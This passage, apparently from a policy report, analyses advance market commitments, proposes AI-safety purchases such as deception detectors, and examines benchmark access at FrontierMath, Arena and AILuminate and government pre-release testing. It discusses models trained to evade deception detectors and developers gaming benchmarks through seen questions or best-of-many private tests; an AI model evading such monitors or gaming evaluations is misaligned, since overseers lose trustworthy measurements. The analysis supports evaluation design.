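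The best-known estimate of the benefit, 700,000 lives saved by early 2020, now looks much too high. *Re-evaluating the impact and cost-effectiveness of pneumococcal conjugate vaccine introduction* (Chen, Ang and colleagues, 2024) uses newer evidence on how well the vaccine works in poorer countries to estimate that it will prevent 697,000 deaths from 2000 to 2030, 517,000 of them after 2019. That leaves about 180,000 for the first two decades, across 112 countries, many of which were never part of the AMC. The margin of error is wide. Both estimates count all the deaths prevented by the vaccine, but only those prevented because it arrived sooner or in larger quantities can be attributed to the AMC.

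### Did the sponsors overpay?

MSF argues that the AMC gave large companies more profit than they needed. Pfizer and GSK received 82% of the $1.5 billion and cut their prices by only about 15% over the decade. The Serum Institute got 5%. The companies did not disclose their costs, so the people who set the $3.50 price had little information to base it on.

Kremer and colleagues reply that sponsors should expect to pay more than cost, because losing the vaccine would be far worse than overpaying for it. They consider a lower offer of $2 a dose, with the savings going to other health programmes. If those programmes could save a year of healthy life for $1,638, roughly the average yearly income in the eligible countries, sponsors could accept at most a 1.5% risk of the companies refusing the lower offer. If the programmes could do it for $150, sponsors could accept a risk of up to 25%.

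This is a good argument for erring on the high side, but a weaker defence of this particular price. Not knowing the companies' costs can be expensive, which is a reason to find out more before making an offer. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the AMC, concede that at least one company would probably have taken part for less, since both continued after the price fell to $2.90. The final evaluation could not settle whether a lower price would have been enough, because Gavi had never bought the vaccine without an AMC and so had no earlier price to compare.

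The subsidy each company received depended on how many doses it promised, not on its price, so Pfizer and GSK had little reason to undercut each other. The sponsors were counting on the Serum Institute to bring prices down, but it entered the market late.

### Buying a place in the Covid-19 queue

The pneumococcal donors were paying for other people's vaccines, whereas in the Covid-19 pandemic governments bought in advance for their own populations. In 2020 the United States promised Pfizer about $2 billion for the first 100 million doses if regulators authorised its vaccine, with an option to buy more. Kremer and colleagues liken this to the all-or-nothing contract in their model. The deal gave Pfizer a reason to invest early and gave Americans a place near the front of the queue.

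COVAX, which Gavi ran with the World Health Organization and others, tried to pool such purchases by having countries pay into a single scheme that would buy several vaccines and divide the doses fairly. Donors paid for the poorer countries' share through a part of COVAX called an AMC. Unlike in the pneumococcal AMC, COVAX negotiated separately with each manufacturer, and the World Health Organization allocated the doses instead of letting countries choose.

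At its launch in June 2020, the COVAX AMC had raised $567 million towards a target of $2 billion, according to Devex's *Gavi launches tool to ensure equitable access to coronavirus vaccine*. Some of this money was left over from the pneumococcal fund. The American contract with Pfizer alone was worth about as much as the target.

Britain and the United States began vaccinating in December 2020. COVAX's first shipment reached Ghana in late February 2021, but deliveries slowed soon afterwards when India, where its main early supplier was based, held back exports to deal with its own outbreak. In May 2021, COVAX was still aiming to obtain 1.8 billion doses for lower-income economies that year, and seven European countries promised to share more than 100 million doses with poorer ones (both figures are from Gavi's *Global leaders renew their commitment*, 2021). Devex's *Gavi COVAX AMC summit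 raises $2.4B, sees new vaccine dose pledges* (2021) reports that a summit the following month raised about $2.4 billion. But richer countries had secured their places in the queue for doses months earlier. At the end of June, Gavi's chair said Africa had the lowest vaccine coverage in the world.

Governments clearly pay more readily for their own citizens than for foreigners. It is less clear how much they were paying to get vaccines first. The best evidence is that Britain and Canada signed contracts directly with manufacturers even though they had also joined COVAX, which let richer countries buy doses for their own people. They may partly have wanted insurance in case some vaccines failed, but the rush for separate deals is hard to explain unless getting doses early was worth a lot to them.

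AI developers might also pay a lot for early use of a tool they urgently needed, but if the tool were software, others would have to wait for it only if its owner made them.

### Two things an AMC for AI safety could buy

AMCs have spread beyond vaccines. Stan's *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)* describes Frontier, a $925 million commitment launched in 2022 to buy the removal of carbon dioxide from the atmosphere. Before then, the world had spent a total of only $30 million on carbon removal. A commenter on the same post mentions a group considering an AMC for AI safety credits, but doesn't explain what a credit would certify.

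Defining what to buy would be the hard part of an advance market commitment for AI safety. A tonne of carbon dioxide is the same whoever removes it, but AI safety has no equivalent unit. A sponsor would have to choose something narrower, with a standard that outsiders can check, buyers who would use it, and few ways to collect the money without doing the work.

One candidate is a mathematical proof that a piece of software is free of a certain kind of security flaw, for example that it never reads parts of a computer's memory that it shouldn't. AI developers would benefit because they rely on ordinary software to protect their models from thieves, and so would banks and cloud companies. Another program can check the proof automatically, so the standard is about as objective as possible.

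Suppliers could still cheat by proving something unimportant, or by stripping a program down until it was easy to verify but no longer useful. A sponsor could prevent much of this by specifying in advance which programs to verify and which properties to prove. It could also hold back part of the payment until companies were running the verified version. Switching takes staff time, so it would cost companies a little even if the proof were free, much like the users' charge in the model.

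Overpaying is a bigger worry. If AI systems make these proofs much cheaper to write after the sponsor promises a price, one that seemed reasonable could end up at many times the cost. To limit this risk, the sponsor could let the price fall each year or ask suppliers to bid. Since people already know how to write such proofs, an ordinary contract to buy a set number of them might work just as well as an AMC.

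The other candidate is a tool that detects when an AI model is deceiving its users. Research on this is far from finished, and an AMC might make more of a difference. The tool would also have few obvious buyers, mainly frontier developers and the institutes that test their models, so a start-up would have good reason to fear a hold-up.

Writing the standard would be much harder, however. Researchers could train some models to lie in known ways, hide them among honest ones, and see which the tool caught. Suppose the standard requires a tool to catch 95% of deceptive answers and wrongly flag no more than 1% of honest ones. If one answer in a thousand is deceptive, 100,000 answers include 100 deceptive ones. A tool that just meets the standard would catch 95 of these but also flag 999 honest answers, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be genuine. That many false alarms could make the tool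 too annoying to use.

A tool could also pass the test by learning to recognise the specific lies that the researchers had planted. Hidden test questions would help, but real deception might look different from the planted lies. Even a tool that worked when tested might fail a year later on a new model, especially if developers had, deliberately or not, trained that model to evade it. The sponsor should therefore spread its payments over several years and repeat the test on new models each time.

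The users' charge would also be less reliable. A country buying a vaccine wants it to work, but an AI developer might prefer a detector that rarely found anything wrong with its models. If developers' choices decided who got paid, suppliers would have a reason to make lenient tools. It would be better to rely on buyers who lose money when a model is deceptive, such as businesses that use AI or their insurers.

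Sponsors would also have to decide how many suppliers to reward. The pneumococcal AMC reserved money for later entrants in the hope that competition would bring prices down. Kremer and colleagues point out that this weakens the reward for being first, which matters more when nobody has a working product yet. For a deception detector, a single large reward might attract more serious attempts. But two detectors built on different principles would be harder to fool than one, so there is a case for paying the runner-up as well.

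So an AMC suits security proofs better than deception detectors, although the lack of a good detector is probably the more serious gap. A sponsor might do better to fund early detection work with grants, then offer an AMC once researchers agree on what counts as a good test.

### Who pays into the fund

An AMC rewards whoever does the research but not the sponsors, so each sponsor still has a reason to let the others pay. Italy and Britain, two of the six donors to the pneumococcal AMC, gave $1.12 billion of the $1.5 billion. The United States, Japan, Germany and France, which all have larger economies than Italy, were not donors. This resembles the pattern Olson described, in which a few members pay most of the cost, except that here the biggest countries were among those that paid nothing.

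AI developers would face the same temptation if they were the sponsors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models companies that race for a prize, commercial leadership, while sharing the risk of a catastrophe. In the model, a disaster at any one company ruins them all, so with three equal companies, each considers only a third of the danger it creates for the group, much as each of the five developers considered only its own 30 cents of benefit from a dollar of research.

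An AMC makes it somewhat easier to pledge money, because sponsors pay only if somebody delivers the tool. But companies that pledge nothing get the same tool. To address this, sponsors could make their pledges conditional on each other's, or get the tool before non-sponsors in return for paying, as governments that bought Covid-19 vaccines early in effect did.

In Gan's model, the contest for leadership accounts for much of the extra danger from racing. This is a reason to be careful with lead times, because a head start would give sponsors one more way to get in front. An AMC that made the tool available to everyone at once would avoid this problem, but it would not slow the race. In Gan's main scenario, which assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if companies race, making every company raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power lowers that chance to 54%. A common limit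 on the share of computing power that goes into making models more capable lowers it to 4%. The numbers depend heavily on the assumptions, but the gap is large enough to suggest that buying more safety research, even through a well-designed scheme, is a poor substitute for slowing down.

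## How non-funders are kept out of evaluation tools

Funders can get early access to an evaluation tool only if someone keeps non-funders out in the meantime. The tool's owner can withhold parts of it, such as the questions, the answers, the software that grades a model's responses, and the results. Owners mostly use six methods, and none keeps non-funders out completely.

| Method | Who controls it | How it leaks |
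|---|---|---|
| Contractual ownership of the questions | Whoever the contract names, often the funder | Rivals write similar questions, or see the originals when their own models take the test |
| Secrecy agreements | Whoever can sue the people who signed | Somebody talks, and the owner may never find out who |
| Held-out test sets | The tester | Developers can record the questions as their models answer them |
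| Tests that run only on the owner's servers | The operator | Developers who take the test repeatedly learn what raises the score |
| Members-only versions, like the test data that Frontier Model Forum members share | The membership body | Members' staff pass material on or change jobs |
| Delayed publication | Whoever holds the results | The lead ends on the publication date, or sooner if somebody reports the results early |

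Held-out questions are especially hard to protect because many of the most capable models run only on their developers' machines, so outside testers have to send the developer every question. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) contrasts this with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, where students forget most of the questions, whereas a developer can store them all and train its next model on them.

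Epoch AI, a research group that tests AI models, tried to keep its questions from the developer of DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it ran the model through another company's servers for data security. That service failed so often that Epoch AI settled for a random sample of 100 problems, which made the score less precise. Evaluators can't take this precaution with a model whose developer doesn't release it for download. Keeping a test on the owner's servers therefore protects the answers and the marking software much better than it protects the questions.

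### FrontierMath and its funder

FrontierMath is a *benchmark* (a standard test for comparing models) made up of very hard mathematics problems. It measures ability rather than safety, but it is an unusually well-documented case of one developer paying for a test also used to evaluate its rivals' models.

When Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024, leading models scored less than 2%. On 20 December OpenAI unveiled o3, a model that scored about 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had supported the benchmark. An Epoch contractor then complained online that the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the connection (Fortune, 2025).

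Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gave the terms in January 2025:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them.
- OpenAI can see all the problems, and the solutions to all except a *holdout* of 50, which Epoch was still finishing.
- Epoch can test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.
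- Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal its involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement and got permission shortly before the o3 announcement.

More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and most believed that only Epoch would use the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. OpenAI had access to the problems, but the secrecy kept its rivals out. Epoch was free to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, and admits it should have done so more systematically.

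Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the FrontierMath problems. One contributor replied that even a written promise would be hard to check. Even without training on them, a developer that has the questions and answers can test small experimental models on them as often as it likes and keep whichever changes raise the score. Rivals get a score only when Epoch tests them. OpenAI has denied using FrontierMath to guide o3's development.

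The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, argued that the holdout was an illusion. If Epoch could pay mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, OpenAI, which had the questions, could pay others to do the same. No other company had this opportunity. Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently.

That prediction was wrong. In April 2025 Epoch published its own test of o3, which scored closer to 10%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*. Epoch says OpenAI may have used better supporting software, more computing power or a different selection of problems. The gap is embarrassing but not much evidence of cheating, because a model that had memorised the answers should have done well on Epoch's test too.

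Romer's objection to the holdout was stronger, and Epoch's later arrangements partly addressed it. FrontierMath now has a main set of problems, Tiers 1–3, and a smaller, harder set, Tier 4. Epoch withheld both the questions and the answers for 20 Tier 4 problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* compares one OpenAI model's results on each part.

| Set | Score where OpenAI has the solutions | Score on the holdout |
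|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

If OpenAI's access had inflated its scores, the model should have done worse on the holdout, but in Tier 4 it did better. Epoch found no statistically significant difference in Tier 4 or in Tiers 1–3. The samples are too small to rule out a modest advantage, since even in Tiers 1–3 a gap of less than about 15 percentage points could easily be due to chance. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, also showed no sign of an advantage, since five of the eight Tier 4 problems it solved were in the holdout, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

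There is little evidence that OpenAI misused its access. The arrangement still damaged trust in the benchmark, because for months outsiders could not tell whether to discount the score.

Keeping the problems private may also have let some errors last longer, because fewer mathematicians could check them. In June 2026 Epoch released a new version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). By September OpenAI's newest model was scoring 98% on Tier 4, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Exclusive access to a test is worth very little once models can pass it without help, and Tier 4 reached that point in a little over a year.

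Epoch has since changed how it sells access. In July 2026 it launched FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems, each with a *verifier*, a program that checks a proposed solution. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that Epoch alone owns the benchmark and sells anyone access to the verifiers to help cover its costs. OpenAI was the only buyer at launch.

A buyer can check as many attempts as it likes, which should improve its chances of solving a problem first. But it cannot memorise an answer that nobody has, and a correct solution is a real discovery however the buyer found it. Some verifiers accept strong numerical evidence instead of a proof, so Epoch waits for a mathematician to confirm a solution before adding it to the headline count. Proofs that software has no security flaws have the same advantage, but tests for deception do not.

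### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types in a request, sees replies from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model. If models i and j have strengths πᵢ and πⱼ, the formula behind the scores gives the chance that i wins as

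πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

On the usual scale for such scores, a model 20 points ahead of another should win about 53% of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests and found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4. Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none.

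Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if the model versions are identical, because each score depends partly on luck. Singh and colleagues, several of whom work for the AI developer Cohere, submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097.

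LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* correctly points out that the identical models' margins of error overlapped, so the difference in their scores was ordinary noise. But a developer who tests several models and picks the highest score benefits from that noise. The margins were about 20 points either way. If they are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena estimates a gain of only about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, which is compatible with that figure because more votes mean less noise. Singh and colleagues also ran simulations that gave gains of 50 to 100 points, but LMArena rightly objects that those numbers depend on how much the simulated versions vary.

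LMArena adds that new votes after release remove the gain from luck but not the gain from picking the version that voters like most, and it considers the latter a benefit to users. This would be less of a benefit in a safety test, since people may prefer a charming model to a careful one. Meta's Llama 4 entry on the leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to voters, and Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

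Large developers also got more data. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) received 29.7% combined. The largest developers had more private versions on the site, and their models appeared in more contests. On some days a single OpenAI or Google model took part in 34% of contests, whereas the start-up Reka never exceeded 3.3%. LMArena says it shows the best models more often because users prefer them.

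A developer that hosts its own model sees every request to the model as it arrives, while the public gets only part of the data, and later. This lead time matters because some requests recur. In the sample Singh and colleagues studied, 7.3% of requests from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January.

To find out how much the data could help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model in the same way, except that 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples came from Arena. They gave each copy 500 difficult requests from ArenaHard, a test built from Arena conversations. The AI model GPT-4o judged whether each copy's replies were better than those of a small Meta model.

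| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 percentage points, a 112% increase. The model's MMLU score did not rise, so Singh and colleagues think it learned to do well on the kind of request Arena gets without becoming better in general. That is plausible, but MMLU is a multiple-choice test and would also not detect a real improvement in conversation.

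LMArena correctly replies that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the experiment does not show a 112% gain on Arena itself. But Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings closely match Arena's, with a correlation of 98.6%. Developers with more Arena data probably have an advantage, though nobody has measured its size on the live site.

These advantages came from developers' scale and their use of private testing, and were not a reward for funding the Arena. LMArena says that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for, and that the largest had more to submit. Without a cap on submissions, a rule that applies equally to everyone can still favour big companies.

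Singh and colleagues recommended limiting how many private versions a developer can test at a time, for example to three, and permanently publishing every score. Arena has adopted neither recommendation. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still allows developers to test several unreleased versions and receive the results and conversation data privately. If they release one of these models, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in.

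### What happens when the funder has seen the questions

SEMATECH's early access to a chip-making machine did not make the machine work any worse for the next buyer. Early access to test questions can make the test useless to everyone else. If a model would pass a share p of the questions without help, and its developer has seen a share f of them and trained it to pass those, its score is

f + (1 − f)p

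The table shows how this would affect a safety test if a developer had seen half the questions.

| Share of questions the model would pass without help | Score after its developer has seen half |
|---|---|
| 40% | 70% |
| 60% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% |

The gain is f(1 − p), so it is largest for the least safe model. If only the developer of the worst model pays for access, its model scores 70% and appears safer than a rival that scored 60% without access. Once customers find out, they stop trusting the score, so the funder loses its advantage and everyone else loses their reason to use the test. This kind of access is therefore worth most to a funder that can keep it secret, which is a good reason to insist that testers disclose it from the start.

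Memorisation can produce large gaps between a model's scores on older and recent problems. Truong and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 solved ten of ten older problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, but none of ten recent ones.

Withholding some questions from the funder limits the damage but makes the scores outsiders can trust less precise. If they trust only the 20 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI has never seen, the margin of error for a model that solves about half of them is roughly 22 percentage points either way, compared with 14 for all 48. A tester that sells access to most of its questions may have too few left to tell models apart.

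Letting developers see safety questions can also make models safer. A model trained to refuse a particular request for help making a weapon is safer when somebody makes that request. Its score is misleading only because readers assume it would do equally well on requests it has not seen. It therefore makes sense to give developers some questions to train on and keep others for the measurement.

### Paying members and a hidden safety test

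AILuminate works this way. It is a safety benchmark from MLCommons, an engineering consortium with more than 125 members. It measures how well a system resists requests meant to draw out dangerous, illegal or undesirable behaviour (Ghosh, Frase and colleagues, 2025, *AILuminate*), and covers 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime.

Each language has about 24,000 test requests, half for practice and half for the official test. At launch, MLCommons published a tenth of the practice set and offered the rest to those who asked. It keeps the official requests private and runs that test itself. According to KMWorld's *MLCommons introduces AILuminate an important benchmark to measure the safety of LLMs*, none of the models MLCommons evaluated had advance access to the requests or any access to the software that marked the replies. MLCommons still has to send the hidden requests to each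 model, so a developer that hosts its own model could record them for later tests.

MLCommons' *Get Involved* page lists membership fees and benefits. Before an increase planned for June 2025, companies with 500 or more employees paid $90,000 a year plus a $90,000 joining fee, and companies with 10 to 499 employees paid $18,000 a year plus an $18,000 joining fee. These companies could vote, join every working group, compete to chair one, submit results to benchmarks and display their logos on the website. The listed benefits do not include seeing AILuminate's hidden requests. Academics and individuals join for free.

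A company also doesn't have to join MLCommons to influence AILuminate, because the working group responsible for it is open to non-members. But MLCommons restricts its groups on training and running AI models to members and *affiliates*, and affiliates can follow the work but not take part in benchmarks. Companies that want to publish results there therefore have a reason to pay for membership. If their fees also help to support AILuminate, this is the kind of bundling that Fang and Norman recommend, in which a commercially useful service helps to fund a safety test that few companies would fund alone. MLCommons does not say on its membership page how it divides the money.

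A member company that helps choose the benchmark's hazard categories might still steer them towards what its own model does well. Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's questions private but publishing what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Outsiders could then notice if the test left out an important danger.

### Rewards that don't reveal the questions

A tester could offer its funders the earliest testing slots. In July 2025, xAI paid Epoch to test its Grok 4 model on FrontierMath and supplied computing credits. This gave xAI no control over the results. Epoch signed no secrecy agreement and published them, including a score of 2% on Tier 4. Because Epoch was in a hurry, it generally marked an answer wrong when xAI's service failed to respond, instead of trying again.

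An early slot is more useful before a release, when the developer can still fix the problems the test reveals. However, a developer that can take the test many times can learn to raise its score without seeing the questions. To limit this, the tester could allow each funder two or three attempts and publish every score. It could also use one set of hidden questions for feedback during development and another for the final score, as the competition website Kaggle does.

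A team of experts trying to break models' safeguards by hand can work on only a few models at once, so early slots are scarce, whereas automated tests have no such queue.

Funders could receive fuller diagnostic reports without anyone having to wait. Everyone could see a model's overall safety grade, while funders would also receive their own model's results in each category and an explanation of its typical mistakes. The explanation should use practice questions, because listing the official questions the model got wrong would reveal them. A developer might still concentrate on whichever category counted most towards its grade. Truong and colleagues describe a model in which the tester announces that it will choose at random between two ways of weighting the results, so a cautious developer has to prepare for both.

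There is good evidence that AI companies will pay for diagnosis of their models. In September 2025, Arena launched a commercial service that sells detailed evaluations, samples of users' feedback and guaranteed delivery dates. By June 2026 its revenue was running at $100 million a year, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The public leaderboard is still free, and Arena promises to evaluate every publicly released model by the same method, whether or not its developer is a customer. Arena's evaluation work is a joint product in Cornes and Sandler's sense, since it provides private advice to paying developers and a ranking to the public.

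A safety tester would probably earn much less than Arena. Arena's feedback helps a company make its chatbot more popular, but few customers would choose a chatbot because of a report on how it responds to people planning a poisoning. Arena now depends on income from companies that it ranks, so its promise of equal treatment will be easier to believe if outsiders can check it. Arena makes this partly possible by publishing its ranking software and a fraction of its data.

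Testers could also give funders old questions once new ones have replaced them, and publish the old ones six months later. Funders would get practice material early, and the current test would stay secret. The new questions would have to be different enough that practising on the old ones did not give away the answers, so the tester would need to keep using part of the funders' money to pay people to write them.

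## Who gets early access to models, and in return for what

A hidden test is no use without a model to try it on, and only the developer can supply a frontier model before its release. The developer can choose who uses the model, for how long, and with which safety restrictions switched off. Early access therefore seems a natural reward for people who fund safety research, though developers have so far given it mainly to governments and to companies that defend important software.

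### How a developer rations a model

In a *staged release*, a developer gives access to a model to a small group first, then to more people, and finally to the public. The early group usually uses *vetted accounts*, which the developer opens only after checking who the applicants are and what they plan to do. A safety researcher with such an account can look for problems while the developer still has time to fix them.

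How much a researcher can learn also depends on how much they can use a model. Developers charge by the *token*, a piece of text typically a little shorter than a word, and can give researchers *usage credits* to spend on tokens. They also limit how fast each account can send requests.

These limits matter because the most worrying behaviour may be rare. If a model gives a dangerous answer to some request with probability p, the chance of never seeing that answer in n attempts is

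(1 − p)ⁿ

If p, the chance of seeing a behavior in one attempt, is one in a thousand, a researcher who tries 1,000 times still has a 37% chance of missing it, and needs about 3,000 attempts to get that below 5%. Testing 200 different requests this thoroughly takes 600,000 attempts. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives a price of $125 per million output tokens for the model Claude Mythos Preview. At that price, the answers alone would cost $150,000 if each were 2,000 tokens long.

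A developer can also let researchers see or change more of the model. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish three degrees of access. With *black-box* access, a tester can only send requests and read the responses. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and *white-box* access gives a full view and lets the tester train the model further.

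| What the developer provides | What a safety researcher can do with it |
|---|---|
| An ordinary account before release | Look for dangerous abilities and jailbreaks |
| The model's written reasoning | Tell a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing to |
| Reduced safeguards, or a "helpful-only" version without refusals | Measure what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards |
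| The probability of each possible next token | Estimate how likely an answer is without waiting for it to appear |
| Fine-tuning (extra training on the researcher's own examples) | Check whether an ability is missing or only hidden by safety training |
| The numbers the model computes as it works | Study how it reaches its answers and find weaknesses that requests alone would miss |

Deeper access is also riskier for the developer. Charnock and colleagues warn that testers can infer details of a model's design from its token probabilities, and that a malicious tester could use an unrestricted version to help plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several developers might also unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with measures that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, confidentiality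 agreements and on-site reading rooms. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, offers a matrix for matching each kind of access to its security risks.

These precautions would reassure a developer less if its competitors were asking for access. A club of AI developers could hardly reward its members by letting them look inside each other's unreleased models, though that access would help safety researchers most. A developer could much more easily give such access to a university or a government.

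### What Britain got for its £100 million

In June 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. The £100 million of public money often mentioned with this promise was not a payment for access. The government had announced it in March for its own taskforce, according to The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023). In return for access, the developers could expect expert testing and perhaps some influence over British policy, which The Next Web saw as a risk.

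It was unclear from the start what the companies had agreed to share. The body that came to test their models, now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), was set up in November 2023. AISI reports that a year later it and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes how, by September 2025, Anthropic was giving AISI access at several stages of development, including to versions the public could not use. But Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

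Outsiders can't easily tell how often the developers kept their promise. Google DeepMind let AISI test Gemini 3 before release. In January 2026, a member of parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The minister replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on testing, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

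The arrangement looked most successful in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company decided not to release it to the public. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get it for safety testing, and published its findings six days after the announcement, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a computer network in three of ten attempts, which no earlier model had done even once. The UK government then used AISI's results in a public letter to business leaders, warning that such abilities were doubling every four months rather than every eight as before.

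In June a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had also had access to Fable, a related model, before its release (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without giving it to AISI first, although comparable American organisations had received it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* adds that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests. OpenAI did let AISI test its GPT-6 Astra model at about the same time.

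Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The official added that the aim was to secure American systems before partners got the models. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind (cited in The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*).

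Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, say that AISI got its access back 17 days after Politico's report. For Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had already released by then, the wait was nearly six weeks.

Britain lost access to models despite spending heavily on AI safety. Stan cites Bloomberg's description of Britain's AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, and AISI also pays for outside research through its Alignment Project. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said AISI had more overall capacity than its American counterpart. But the American testers kept their access because of their location. For the same reason, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called any British strategy that relied on AISI for more than two years "unserious".

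Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, but point out that it depends on developers' goodwill because it has no legal power to demand a model. In November 2026 British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed this among the gaps in the country's AI rules (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). A law could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it would help less if the US government forbade the developer to hand the model over, since the developer might then launch later in Britain or not at all.

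### American testing agreements

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. A spokesperson told Axios that the older agreements continue on updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026).

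By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings, where officials can draw on knowledge of real threats that developers cannot buy. NIST mentions no payment in either direction. A developer gets free expert testing and one main point of contact in government, while the government learns early what new models can do.

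In June 2026 President Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government powerful models up to 30 days before a wider release, according to Fortune (2026). RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the government would get them before any other "trusted partner". The plan officials discussed with companies in August covered only closed models, which stay under their developers' control (TechCentral.ie, *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release*, 2026). Leaving out open models is odd, because a developer can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

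The companies may have been less free to refuse than "voluntary" suggests. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the government told Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic disputed the instruction but took the models offline. It was able to offer Fable 5 abroad again in July. The episode gave developers a new reason to cooperate, since it showed that the government could stop them from serving customers. Permission to release a model is probably worth far more to a developer than any research grant, but a private research fund cannot give that permission.

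### Project Glasswing and the GPT-5.6 preview

Anthropic chose the first users of Mythos Preview based on the systems they defended. Project Glasswing, launched on 7 April 2026, gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They could use the model to find and fix security flaws in their own systems and in open-source software.

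In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)). New members had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview, which began on 26 June, was smaller and depended more on the government. Around 20 companies got access, each with the government's approval, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in a memo that officials were approving access customer by customer (Quartz, 2026). The US government had never before asked a developer to restrict a model ahead of its launch, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks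 OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

| | Project Glasswing | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|
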